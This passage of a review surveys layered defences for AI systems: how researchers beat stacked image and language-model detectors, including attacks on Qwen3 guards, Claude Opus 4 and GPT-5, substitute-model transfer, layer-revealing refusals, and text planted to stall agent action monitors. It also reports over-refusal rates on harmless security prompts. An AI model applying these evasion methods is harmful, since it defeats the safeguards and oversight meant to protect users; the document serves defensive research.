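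The first, called feature squeezing, runs the classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed pixels. It flags the picture if the answers differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two together should handle both kinds of change. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy on an even mix of clean and altered pictures, against attackers who did not take the defence into account.

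The second combination, specialists+1, had one classifier that covered every class and others that each covered only some. Its designers expected that no attack could fool all the classifiers at once. The third combined three detectors, from Gong, Metzen and Feinman and their colleagues, that had not been designed to work together. It rejected a picture if any of the three flagged it.

He and colleagues beat the three detectors by taking the highest of their scores and treating it as a single detector's score. This let them use the same merged function that Carlini and Wagner had used against one detector at a time. Every attack on the three combinations succeeded on every picture tested, so the table compares the average distortion the attacks needed. Distortions in different rows are not directly comparable, because the classifiers and pictures differ.

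| Combination | Pictures | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

On MNIST, fooling full feature squeezing required 23% more distortion than fooling its stronger part, colour reduction, alone. Fooling specialists+1 required 81% more than fooling an unprotected classifier, and fooling the three detectors required about 60% more. Despite these increases, He and colleagues judged all the distortions small, and those for the three detectors imperceptible.

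On CIFAR-10, beating all of feature squeezing took less distortion than beating colour reduction alone, probably because the search for pictures that beat colour reduction was poor. The model gave almost the same wrong answer for all three versions of each picture that beat feature squeezing, so most of those pictures should also have beaten colour reduction.

He and colleagues also tested whether pictures made to fool one of the three detectors would fool the others. Pictures aimed at Gong's detector fooled Feinman's 96% of the time and Metzen's 43% of the time. Those aimed at Feinman's fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. Feinman's detector therefore added little to the other two, though each of them could catch most attacks aimed only at Feinman's. This did not stop an attacker who targeted all three together. Combining these weak defences did not make a strong one, but the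 study provides less evidence about combinations of stronger parts.

### A language defence attacked one layer at a time

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a system like the guarded chatbot. The researchers came mainly from FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their main model was Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model with 14 billion parameters. One detector checked each request and another checked each answer.

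The test used six different models as detectors, all smaller than the main model, with thresholds set so that each system refused 15% of harmless queries. This rate is too high for most real products, so the test favoured the defender. The harmful queries came from ClearHarm, a set of weapons-related requests with no plausible innocent purpose. An attack counted as successful only if an automated judge gave the answer the highest possible harm rating.

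The ordinary attack that worked best overall succeeded on 99% of ClearHarm requests when the main model had no detectors. It still succeeded on 84% when Llama Guard 4, Meta's purpose-built detector, checked the model's inputs and outputs. The best detector was Gemma 2, a general language model from Google prompted with instructions and a few examples. When Gemma 2 checked both inputs and outputs, each of the three ordinary attacks tested succeeded on 0% of requests.

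McKenzie and colleagues then attacked the Gemma 2 system with a method aimed at each layer in turn. They could not see the detectors' parameters or scores, but they could tell which part of the system had blocked each attempt. The best of the four attacks they tested in full succeeded on 71% of requests. They spent about $1,000 on computing, plus a considerable amount on earlier experiments to find good settings.

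Both tests used the same attack on the main model, so most of the difference comes from targeting the detectors. In the notation used earlier, the success rate is 99% without detectors (A), 0% when the attack ignores them (U) and at least 71% when it targets them (K). The detectors lowered the success rate by 99 percentage points in the ordinary test, but by at most 28 when the attack targeted them.

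Those 28 points came largely from interference between the parts of the attack. The additions that fooled the detectors made the attack on the main model less effective, even when the researchers removed the detectors. In the simple model above, q was somewhat below 1. McKenzie and colleagues had optimised against each layer separately, and suggest that future attacks could take the interference into account. They repeated the experiment with other main models and a broader set of harmful requests, and the attack's success rate stayed above 30% in every case.

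McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 by attacking each layer separately, though with different methods. Their attack on Opus 4 succeeded on 79% of 100 harmful questions about biological weapons, and on all of them when they allowed rewording. Both companies then fixed some of the vulnerabilities. However, the researchers had Anthropic's permission, and say they sent so many harmful requests that their account would otherwise have been banned.

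### Can the attacker tell which layer said no?

How much work it takes to attack a layered system depends on how far the attacker can probe each layer separately. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. The last column applies them to the example in which each layer takes 1,000 tries.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Run each part on its own | About 3,000 tries, if the solutions can be combined |
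| Semi-separable | Send requests only through the whole system, but see which part blocked them | About 3,000 tries, if progress against earlier layers is kept |
| Inseparable | See only whether the whole attempt worked | Up to about a billion tries |

The 71% result came from an attack with semi-separable access. An attacker with this access has to get past the layers in order, because a request blocked at the first layer gives no information about the later ones. Even so, progress on each layer can carry over to the next.

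A system's responses can unintentionally reveal which layer blocked a request. A detector may return a fixed message, while the main model words its refusals differently. An input detector can respond sooner than an output detector, which must wait for an answer to check. Claude Opus 4's responses showed which layer had blocked a request, and researchers could work it out for GPT-5 from its behaviour over several requests.

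McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend making every refusal look alike. The developer can have the main model write the refusal even when a detector made the decision. The developer can also run blocked requests through all the remaining stages, so that response times don't show which stage blocked them. This takes some extra computing, but only on blocked requests.

Unlike hiding a detector's design, hiding which layer blocked an attempt can work even if the attacker knows the design, because knowing that there are three layers doesn't reveal which one responded. But it is difficult to hide this completely. The conference version of *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) calls complete concealment, or inseparable access, "probably unrealistic". Engineers in other fields have repeatedly found that systems leak information through details such as timing.

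An attacker can also avoid the problem by developing the attack on a stand-in system first. McKenzie and colleagues used a stand-in with different, simpler detectors that they controlled completely, then tried the attack on the Gemma 2 system. It succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm requests, for about $30 of computing. It needed at most 40 attempts per request on the real system, which gives a developer less chance to notice.

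This attack was not quite blind, because the researchers saved time by testing versions of it on the target's individual detectors to choose the most promising ones. They say an attacker could have tested them on the whole system instead, but they did not try this. They also say the attack in this form would not work against output detectors that check an answer while the main model is still writing it, as some products do.

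FAR.AI advises developers to keep detectors separate from public models so that such stand-ins are less useful. McKenzie and colleagues add that developers should not offer their detectors as public moderation services, and could train them on private data or start from a model that nobody else has. They did not measure how much any of these changes would help. FAR.AI's summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, still calls defence in depth "a sound principle", provided that developers test the whole system against attacks designed for several layers.

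### Layers that look for different things

Defenders can reply that the Gemma 2 system was a poor example of layering. It used the same model at both ends, so the layers were likely to have similar weaknesses. Layers that rely on different signals should fail on different inputs.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides good evidence for this on ordinary inputs. Yang studied layers that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. One layer is a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others are language models that judge whether the action is safe. Yang tested the layers on 560 actions that a system should block.

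Two of the language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

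Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. For the rules and one judge, the result is about 2.1. Across all pairs tested, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little.

A layer can be independent and still miss a lot. The rules hardly covered cloud computing, and they missed 53% of a separate set of actions involving it. Improving a layer also does not always help the whole system. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that got past any combination of three judges.

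Yang's study had no adaptive attacker, and the data were not enough to show that the rules and judges were fully independent. An attacker who has read the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rule layer then contributes nothing, no matter how independent its errors were from the judges' errors before.

Munirathinam (2026), the developer of an open-source tool for detecting prompt injection, argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that different signals also help against informed attackers. The paper proposes adding "mechanistically independent" signals borrowed from other fields. One detector compares text with known attacks using a method biologists developed for comparing genetic sequences. Another looks for sudden changes in writing style. An attacker would have to evade all the detectors at once, which Munirathinam considers strictly harder than evading a stronger version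 of one detector.

The sequence detector caught 19 of 20 attacks and the style detector caught all 20, but neither caught any of the attacks designed to evade it. The full set of detectors caught all 20 of the attacks designed to evade the style detector, and it still caught 14 with its main language-model classifier switched off.

This shows that an attack on one layer doesn't automatically beat the rest. Munirathinam did not try attacking every layer, so we can't tell from this test what would happen then. The classifier alone also caught all 20 attacks, so the full set of layers did no better here than its strongest layer. The samples are small, and Munirathinam was testing his own tool.

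Anthropic's work also suggests that the choice of signals matters more than the number of layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced separate input and output detectors with one that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without the request. McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, had hidden the user's request from their output detector so that text that fooled the input detector could not directly fool both.

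Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair of detectors, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the single replacement. The replacement had about half as many per query, but it also used a larger model to check answers and cost 50% more to run. Cunningham and colleagues later combined a text detector with a small one that reads the main model's internal activity. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the two seemed to pick up different signs of an attack, and the combination could be more robust than either alone.

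### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layered safeguards against an attacker who knows the layers and targets them all together. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected chatbot from 2023. These included a perplexity filter, two detectors that monitor the chatbot's internal activity and a guard model with 8 billion parameters. They then used automated attacks to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests, with three runs for each defence.

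The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Alone, it reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. All seven safeguards together reduced it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A different kind of attack, using a thirtieth of the search effort, got past the guard model 19% of the time.

The other six safeguards are more informative about layering. The strongest of them alone held attack success to 65%. When the researchers attacked each safeguard separately, they beat all six on 47% of requests, which suggested that attacks on the combined defence would succeed about as often. They succeeded on 57%. One likely reason is that an attack that sometimes fails by chance has six opportunities to fail in six separate tests, but only one when the layers are tested together.

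Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. The safeguards worked in different ways, but several almost never reacted to the attackers' prompts at the thresholds chosen. Much of the remaining overlap came from the requests, because the chatbot answered some far more readily than others. Better safeguards around a newer chatbot might work better together, but a developer would have to attack the combination to find out.

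Using different signals makes the layers' errors more independent, so the layers are less likely to all miss the same attack, but it also leads to more false alarms for honest users. If any layer can block a request, a harmless request has to get past all of them. Three layers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests together flag almost 3% if their errors are independent, but only 1% if they always flag the same requests.

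In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, interactions between the layers made this worse. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests drew a refusal in at least one of the tests. When all seven ran together, the system refused 83. It also refused 398 of 400 requests from a separate set of harmless ones that chatbots often mistake for harmful.

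## Can a detector's design be kept secret, and is that secret worth having?

A developer can keep a detector's exact parameters secret for a while, but attackers often don't need them. In tests on images, attackers who trained their own version of a detector on different data got past the original up to 98% of the time, although they usually had to change the images more than an attacker with full access would. Keeping the parameters secret can delay attacks and make them harder, but it protects a system less reliably than keeping a cryptographic key secret.

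### How attackers learn about a detector

Many designers publish how their detectors work. Even if a paper leaves out the code and parameters, an attacker may learn enough from it to build a similar detector, as Carlini and Wagner did for most of the detectors they broke. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) rebuilt an image detector called SafetyNet from its paper. They chose their own values for certain thresholds because the SafetyNet paper didn't explain how to set them.

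Companies often publish less about their detectors. But if a company builds its detector on a model that anyone can download, attackers can start from the same model and only need to guess what the company changed.

Parameters can also leak. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) consider a breach of a valuable model "a question of when, not if". They note that thieves can get into a company's servers by exploiting unpatched software, tricking employees with targeted emails or planting code through a supplier. Some can also work out a model from side effects of the hardware that runs it.

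A detector's outputs can reveal its design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a defence that adds one fixed, secret set of numbers to a classifier's output. An attacker who knows the original output can subtract it from the altered one to recover the secret numbers.

### Copies that are good enough

Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between answers. An attacker can therefore build a *substitute*, a model that behaves like the hidden one, and run gradient descent on that instead. The attacker can train the substitute on data like the defender's, or send inputs to the real system and train the substitute to give the same answers.

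The two models' boundaries won't match exactly, so a picture that only just fools the substitute may fail on the original. Raising κ, the margin by which the picture fools the substitute, makes success more likely but distorts the picture more.

Carlini and Wagner tested the first method on several of the ten detectors they studied. To test Grosse's detector, they split the MNIST training pictures in half, trained one copy of the defence on each half, attacked the first copy with full access to it, and tried the resulting pictures on the second. The other tests were similar. The table gives the results, with distortion measured as before.

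| Defence | What the attacker had | Success on the real system | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Classifier trained on the other half of the data | 98% | 5.1 |
| Grosse's extra class | Copy trained on the other half | 98% | 5.3 |
| Metzen's detector | The real classifier, and a detector trained on the other half | 84%, or 98% with more distortion | 28% higher for the 98% result |
| Feinman's comparison with training pictures | 5% of the data, none of it used by the defender | Succeeded (no rate given) | Same as with full access |
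| Feinman's dropout | Copy trained on different data | 90%, or 98% with more distortion | 3.68, or 4.23 for the 98% result |

Hiding the parameters did make attacks harder. Attackers with full access needed a mean distortion of 2.05 to fool the unprotected classifier, while those without access needed 5.1. Grosse's detector added only about 0.2 to either figure, so in this experiment secrecy hindered attackers far more than the detector did. However, the classifier was secret too. In the test of Metzen's method, where attackers had the real classifier and lacked only the detector, 84% of pictures transferred without extra distortion.

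In the tests, the substitute's training data was usually as large and as good as the defender's, which favoured the attacker. A company that trains its detector on private records of real attacks has data that outsiders can't easily match.

### Copying a detector by asking it questions

SafetyNet was meant to deny attackers useful gradients. It rounds the classifier's internal activations to a few fixed levels and passes the result to a detector whose own gradients are of little use in an attack. It also rejects any picture for which the classifier's top two choices score too close together.

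Hashemi and colleagues assumed an attacker who could see the system's scores but none of its parameters, and who didn't know which part of the classifier the detector used as input. They made many copies of the pictures they wanted to alter, added different amounts of random noise, and recorded the scores. They trained substitutes for the classifier and the detector to reproduce those scores. The substitutes were ordinary networks, so gradient descent worked on them. On handwritten digits, the attack got past both the real classifier and the real detector 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 3.37.

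Another defence, Defense-GAN, redraws each picture with an image generator trained on clean pictures, and flags the original if the two differ too much. Attacks made with a substitute trained on this defence's scores succeeded on only 12 of 15 digits, perhaps because redrawing removed most of the noise the method relies on. Attacks made with a second substitute, trained on ordinary labelled digits with noise added, succeeded on all 100 digits. But Hashemi and colleagues had set the detector's threshold themselves, loosely enough to accept every clean digit the classifier got right. A stricter threshold might have caught some of the attacks.

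For an ordinary digit classifier, an attack developed on a substitute model needed a mean distortion of 1.57, compared with 1.25 for an attack with full access. This gap is much smaller than the one Carlini and Wagner found. The experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that Hashemi's attacker could query the real system and test every attempt against it. The attacker needed the system to score tens of thousands of pictures, which a developer might notice.

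The best evidence that attacks transfer between language model defences is that the STACK attack, when developed on a stand-in system, succeeded on 33% of requests to a defence with different detectors.

### Why parameters make a poor key

A defender could accept that the design will become known and keep the parameters secret instead, like a cipher's key. A cipher's key may be only 128 bits long, so it is easy to store in a protected chip. But Llama Guard 4's 12 billion parameters take up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, and every server that runs the detector needs a copy.

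Keys are also random, whereas a detector's parameters come from training, which makes detectors built for the same job behave more alike. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* that retraining a model from a different random start, or on the same data in a different order, tends to produce a model that is vulnerable to the same attacks.

A detector's secret design is least like a cipher key when an attacker has a near-copy of it. A good cipher's key recovers only nonsense if one digit is wrong, but an attacker who trained a copy of Grosse's defence on the wrong half of the data could still beat the original 98% of the time.

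Replacing a detector is also much slower than replacing a key, because the developer has to train another and sometimes collect new data. One set of about 10,000 skin-cancer pictures took 20 years to gather. Retraining on the same data takes less work, but may not help much. Shan and colleagues made attacks on leaked image classifiers and tried them on the replacements. The attacks worked 87% of the time on average, even though the replacements had been trained to be different.

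### Adding a real key

Some designers have tried adding a separate secret key instead. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes an image classifier whose design is public except for a key used in a secret processing step. Its tests leave out attackers who can see inside that step. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key controls how the system transforms each picture before classifying it, and changing the key means retraining the classifier. The defence assumes that attackers can't see the classifier's output for pictures processed with the correct key. That would be hard to guarantee in a public service, which gives its users that output.

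*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence. It proposes a successor with several secret components, which allows the system to vary its processing at random.

Detectors can also have keys. The one in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) calculates a code for each picture and checks whether it matches the signature of any class. The algorithm is public, but the design parameters are secret and have exponentially many possible values. A huge number of possible keys protects a cipher well because only the right one decrypts the message. An attacker facing a detector only needs to find a picture that it accepts, which doesn't require finding the key, and the detector may accept the same picture under many keys.

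*Sitatapatra* (2019) puts keys to a more modest use. It builds different keys into copies of an image classifier to stop an attack made on one copy from transferring to another. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who can send inputs to one copy and watch its outputs can still attack that copy by standard methods. *The Taboo Trap* similarly suggests that a vendor could give its mass-market and industrial products different keys, so that nobody could practise on the cheap version and then attack the expensive one.

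Keys of this kind limit how far an attack can spread. This is useful to a company that sells thousands of separate devices, although *Sitatapatra* describes a separate key for every cheap device as impractical. The keys help much less with a chatbot that all users reach through the same service, because attackers can practise on the system they want to beat.

### A different detector for every input

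An attacker who has a copy of a detector can test attacks on it in private. If the detector catches 99.9% of attacks, the attacker can make a few thousand, run them all through the copy and submit only the few that pass. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024) argue in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* that no fixed detector can prevent this unless it is perfect. They propose building a large bank of detectors and picking a few at random for each input, so that an attack that passed the attacker's own tests may still be caught when it is submitted.

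Each detector, called a fingerprint, is the average activity of 50 neurons chosen at random from the classifier's later layers. A fingerprint is useful if this average differs enough between clean pictures of a class and pictures altered to look like that class. There are an enormous number of ways to choose 50 neurons from thousands, and two choices will usually have few neurons in common, so fooling one fingerprint shouldn't automatically fool another.

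Sets of 20 fingerprints caught 94 to 99% of altered photographs while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. The detection rate depended on the classifier, the attack and the way of combining fingerprints. But the attacks were made without taking the fingerprints into account, so these results don't show how well the design works against the attacker it was meant to stop. The researchers also sampled 100,000 fingerprints at a time and used the best 20. A defence that draws at random from a large bank would have to use weaker ones as well.

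An attacker who knows the design can look for a picture that passes under most selections of fingerprints, so they don't have to predict which selection will be used. Carlini and Wagner beat Feinman's dropout detector this way. But they concluded that its randomness had made an attack with full access nearly as hard as one without the parameters, and they called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

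Randomness also lets an attacker succeed by resubmitting the same input. A fixed detector that catches a picture once will catch it every time, but a randomised one that catches it 99% of the time will probably let it through at least once in 100 attempts.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They compared three image defences that use random noise with versions that used the same noise every time. Against attackers with full access, two of the three were about as robust with fixed noise as with random noise. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to each picture, then cleans it up with an image generator. Under attack, it got 88% of pictures right with random noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, but it did as well with three fixed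 patterns used in turn as with fully random noise. Three fixed patterns provide little secrecy, so the extra protection may have come from disrupting the attacker's search, which a better search could overcome.

Lucas and colleagues studied classifiers, not detectors, and assumed that repeated attempts are easy and carry no risk. That assumption doesn't hold for a chatbot user whose account may be closed after a few dozen blocked requests. A randomised detector can still help in that case, because it makes the attacker do some of their testing on the live system, where the developer can see and count the attempts, instead of in private.

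### Replacing a model after a leak

Shan and colleagues designed Neo for companies that discover a thief has copied their image classifier. Neo deploys a new version with a filter that detects attacks crafted using the stolen one. To make the versions differ, the developer adds a different set of unrelated, computer-generated pictures to each version's training data. This lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than one percentage point.

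The filter works because an attacker fits each altered picture closely to the stolen version. For each input x, it calculates

Δ = loss on the new version − loss on the stolen version

Each loss measures how far a version is from confidently giving x the label that the new version chose. A clean picture has about the same loss on both versions, so Δ is close to zero. An attack has a very low loss on the stolen version, which the attacker used to make it, and usually a higher loss on the new version. The filter flags the picture if Δ is above a threshold. After several thefts, it compares the new version with every stolen one and uses the largest difference.

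After one theft, the filter caught at least 99% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of clean pictures. Each further theft helps the attacker, who can look for pictures that fool all the stolen versions at once and so fit each one less closely. On CIFAR-10, Δ for one type of attack fell from 1.62 after one theft to 0.60 after seven, when the filter caught 81% of those attacks. Shan and colleagues found that Neo survived an average of 7 to 11 thefts, depending on the pictures and the attack, before attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time. Existing methods adapted for the same purpose survived fewer than two on average.

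The researchers also tested seven attacks designed to evade Neo, and the most effective lowered the average number of thefts it could withstand by 1.7. One attack deliberately used inputs that fell short of the best fit to the stolen versions. It fooled the new classifier less than 36% of the time, and it evaded the filter in 37% of those cases. Shan and colleagues expect that someone could design stronger attacks.

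At a 20% success rate, an attacker needs about five attempts on average, which could be far too few if a single success is dangerous. Neo also relies on the company noticing each theft and on attackers not being able to get a similar model easily elsewhere. A detector built on a public model might not meet the second condition. Because the filter has to run every stolen version, classifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 35 milliseconds instead of 5 after seven thefts. A thief who steals the latest version also gets all the earlier ones.

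Ding and colleagues tried to make the versions differ more. They trained 50 candidate classifiers with different extra pictures, then repeatedly picked the one that best resisted attacks made on all the versions already in the sequence. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on one version worked on another only 19% of the time on average. But when an attacker had stolen seven versions, attacks made on all seven together worked on the eighth 75% of the time. Adding Neo's filter lowered this to 22.5%.

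An attacker who steals a cipher key learns nothing about a new one chosen at random, but each stolen model makes the next easier to attack. Preparing replacements is also slow, because training 50 candidates takes about 50 times as long as training one. But a developer can train them in advance and replace a stolen model immediately.

### Should developers publish how their detectors work?

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* concedes that hiding a well-built system can make its flaws harder to find, since attackers must first work out what they are facing, but it objects to relying on this. It describes how companies and governments once shared sensitive data after removing people's names, believing this made the data anonymous. Organisations became more careful after researchers identified individuals in data released by AOL and Netflix. The same could happen with detectors if outsiders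 can examine them, but the paper notes that the terms of service of many AI products prohibit or discourage such research.

The paper also recommends that developers state which threats a system does not cover. They can do this without publishing any parameters. A customer who knows that a detector was never tested against informed attackers can plan for its failure. The paper also describes the security field's usual compromise for newly found flaws, in which researchers tell the company privately and publish after a delay.

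The paper itself supports the case for secrecy with its observation that publishing the measure an AI system is trying to optimise can make that measure easier to game. According to the paper, this problem has no good parallel in ordinary security. A detector's score is a measure of this kind, and an attacker who has the formula can lower the score without making the input any less harmful.

The researchers who broke the layered defence in STACK also favour some secrecy, as their advice to keep detectors private shows. Secrecy can buy a developer time, but its value depends on how the detector performs once the time runs out. If attackers know the detector for a share s of the period it is in use, their average success rate over the period is

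(1 − s) × U + s × K

In the earlier example, attackers who did not know the detector's design succeeded on 5% of requests, while those who knew it succeeded on 70% in one case and 15% in the other. If attackers know the design for a quarter of the time, their average success rate is about 21% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. Secrecy lowers the average in both cases, but in the first, attackers still succeed on 70% of requests while they know the design, and the developer may not know that they have learned it.

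A developer can also publish a detector's full design and still tell users only whether it blocked their request, without revealing the detailed scores that Hashemi and colleagues' attack relied on. In their tests, two older attacks that didn't use the protected system's scores often failed or changed the digits so much that people would have had trouble reading them.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) also describes a detector that gives partly random verdicts on doubtful inputs, so that someone probing it learns only roughly where its boundary lies. However, some honest users get the wrong verdict by chance, and a patient attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) suggests monitoring requests for patterns that indicate somebody is trying to evade or copy the model. All these measures depend on the attacker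 having to query the developer's own system. Once the parameters leak, the attacker can query a private copy as often as necessary and see every score.

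## Does a detector give attackers something new to attack?

A detector that can only block doesn't give attackers a new way to get a forbidden answer. But it can help attackers who want something else, such as to cut off honest users or learn what other people have sent to the system.

### Why blocking cannot add successes

Picture every possible input as a point on a page. Draw one circle, M, around the inputs that make the main model give the attacker what they want. Draw another, D, around the inputs that the detector lets through. Without the detector, every point in M is a successful attack. With it, only the points where the circles overlap succeed. The overlap lies inside M, so it can't contain anything that wasn't in M already:

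M ∩ D ⊆ M

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 prompts work on the main model and the detector lets 6 of those through. The attacker now has 6 working prompts instead of 20. A useless detector would leave all 20, but no detector could increase the number. Knowing exactly how the detector works helps an attacker find the 6, but doesn't make any other prompts work.

A measured success rate can still be higher with a detector than without one. The rule is about which inputs work, and an attacker's search may happen to find more of them in one test than in another.

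The rule also assumes that the attacker wants an answer. A detector can help an attacker who wants the system to refuse. The system refuses an input if either the main model or the detector rejects it, so adding a detector can only enlarge the set of refused inputs.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Many of the extra refusals happen without an attacker. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Each day, the detector catches 95 attacks and flags 9,999 harmless requests, which is about 105 false alarms for each attack caught.

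In general, if a share π of requests are attacks, d is the share of attacks caught and f is the false positive rate, the number of false alarms per attack caught is

(1 − π) × f / (π × d)

Catching every attack would lower the number of false alarms per attack caught only from 105 to 100, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would lower it to about 10. To raise no more false alarms than real ones, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500. On a service where one request in 100 was an attack, the same detector would raise only about one false alarm per attack caught.

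People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that the effect makes computer intrusions hard to detect, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that his warning still applies. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models for spotting malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms than even their designers expected. The designers preferred to have analysts sort through the alarms rather than risk missing attacks. False alarms are worse for a chatbot's users than for those analysts, because the detector blocks a request before anyone has looked at it.

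In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the same effect for two prompt-injection detectors that had done almost perfectly on ordinary test data. With 999 harmless requests for every attack, only 7.0% of one detector's alarms and 3.8% of the other's would be correct.

The two detectors also raise more false alarms on some topics than on others. They wrongly flagged 31% and 46% of harmless prompts about security taken from public collections. Shire and Kim picked these prompts to expose the problem, so the rates don't show how often the detectors would fail in ordinary use. But they suggest that someone who asks a chatbot how to protect a system from prompt injection is much more likely to be refused than someone who asks for a recipe.

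More training reduced false positives mainly on prompts similar to the new training examples. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples that contained security language. The better detector's false positive rate then fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections.

Whether 105 false alarms are too many depends on what the detector prevents. A company might accept them to stop one person from getting help with a chemical weapon, but not to stop one rude poem.

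### Making the detector block other people

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for short pieces of text that would make a safeguard reject any harmless request they were added to. With full access to Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's detector, they found text of about 30 characters that blocked more than 97% of harmless requests. Without access to its parameters, they blocked 51 to 87%, depending on where in the request they inserted the text.

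The attack transferred unevenly between models. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 66% of requests, but caused OpenAI's GPT-4o to block fewer than 1%. Even text developed on GPT-4o itself caused it to block only 12 to 16%. GPT-4o and some of the other models the researchers tested were chatbots trained to refuse, not separate detectors. A system can therefore have this weakness without a detector, although adding one gives the attacker a second target.

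The attacker also has to get the text into somebody else's requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest tampering with the template that a user's software adds to each request, either by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a malicious template. An attacker who can do that could often do more damage in other ways, though blocked requests may attract less notice than a crashed program.

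Agents make the attacker's job easier because they read web pages and files that strangers can write. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, attacked language-model detectors that reason about each of an agent's actions before allowing it. Text planted in what the agent read made these detectors reason for 13 to 63 times as long as usual by giving them more of their normal task to do. The researchers developed the text on one openly available detector, and it worked unchanged on eight other models. Six older methods of slowing language models down lengthened the reasoning by 20% at most, probably because they were meant to distract the detector from its task.

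On a test shopping site, the attack lengthened the average check from 1.3 seconds to 35. When several agents shared a detector, a single check took more than 12 minutes, and even agents that had read nothing malicious waited around two minutes for their turn.

A time limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer has to decide whether to block or allow unchecked actions when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tried both options on ten shopping tasks. The agent had completed five of these tasks without an attack. It completed three when the system blocked unchecked actions. When the system allowed them, the agent completed six, but in one task it entered payment details and submitted the payment without a check.

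Even then, the subset argument holds. When actions go through unchecked, the user still has the protection they would have had without a detector. Letting them through becomes dangerous if the developer has removed some other protection because the detector was there.

False alarms can also weaken a detector by making people ignore it. *EchoGram*, by the security company HiddenLayer, describes attacks that could overwhelm a detector with false positives until its operators stop trusting it. Operators may already distrust a detector that raises 105 false alarms for each real one, even without such an attack.

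### What a verdict can reveal

A detector's verdict gives the sender some information about how the detector reached it. In the STACK study, attackers used refusals to tell which layer had blocked them. Developers can make this harder by making all refusals look alike. Information from verdicts helps an attacker get past the detectors, but the attacker still can't get more out of the main model than they could have with no detectors. Verdicts do a new kind of harm when they depend on data that should stay private, because they can reveal some of it.

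*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) gives an example from image classification. Somebody attacking a classifier without seeing its parameters often sends a long series of nearly identical pictures, so one type of detector remembers past pictures and rejects any that closely resemble them. It compares pictures from all users, so anyone can submit a picture and learn from a rejection that somebody else has already sent it. The researchers tested this on 2,000 pictures, half of which users had already sent, and correctly identified whether each one had been sent. Keeping a separate record for each user would prevent this, but attackers could then avoid detection by spreading their pictures across several accounts.

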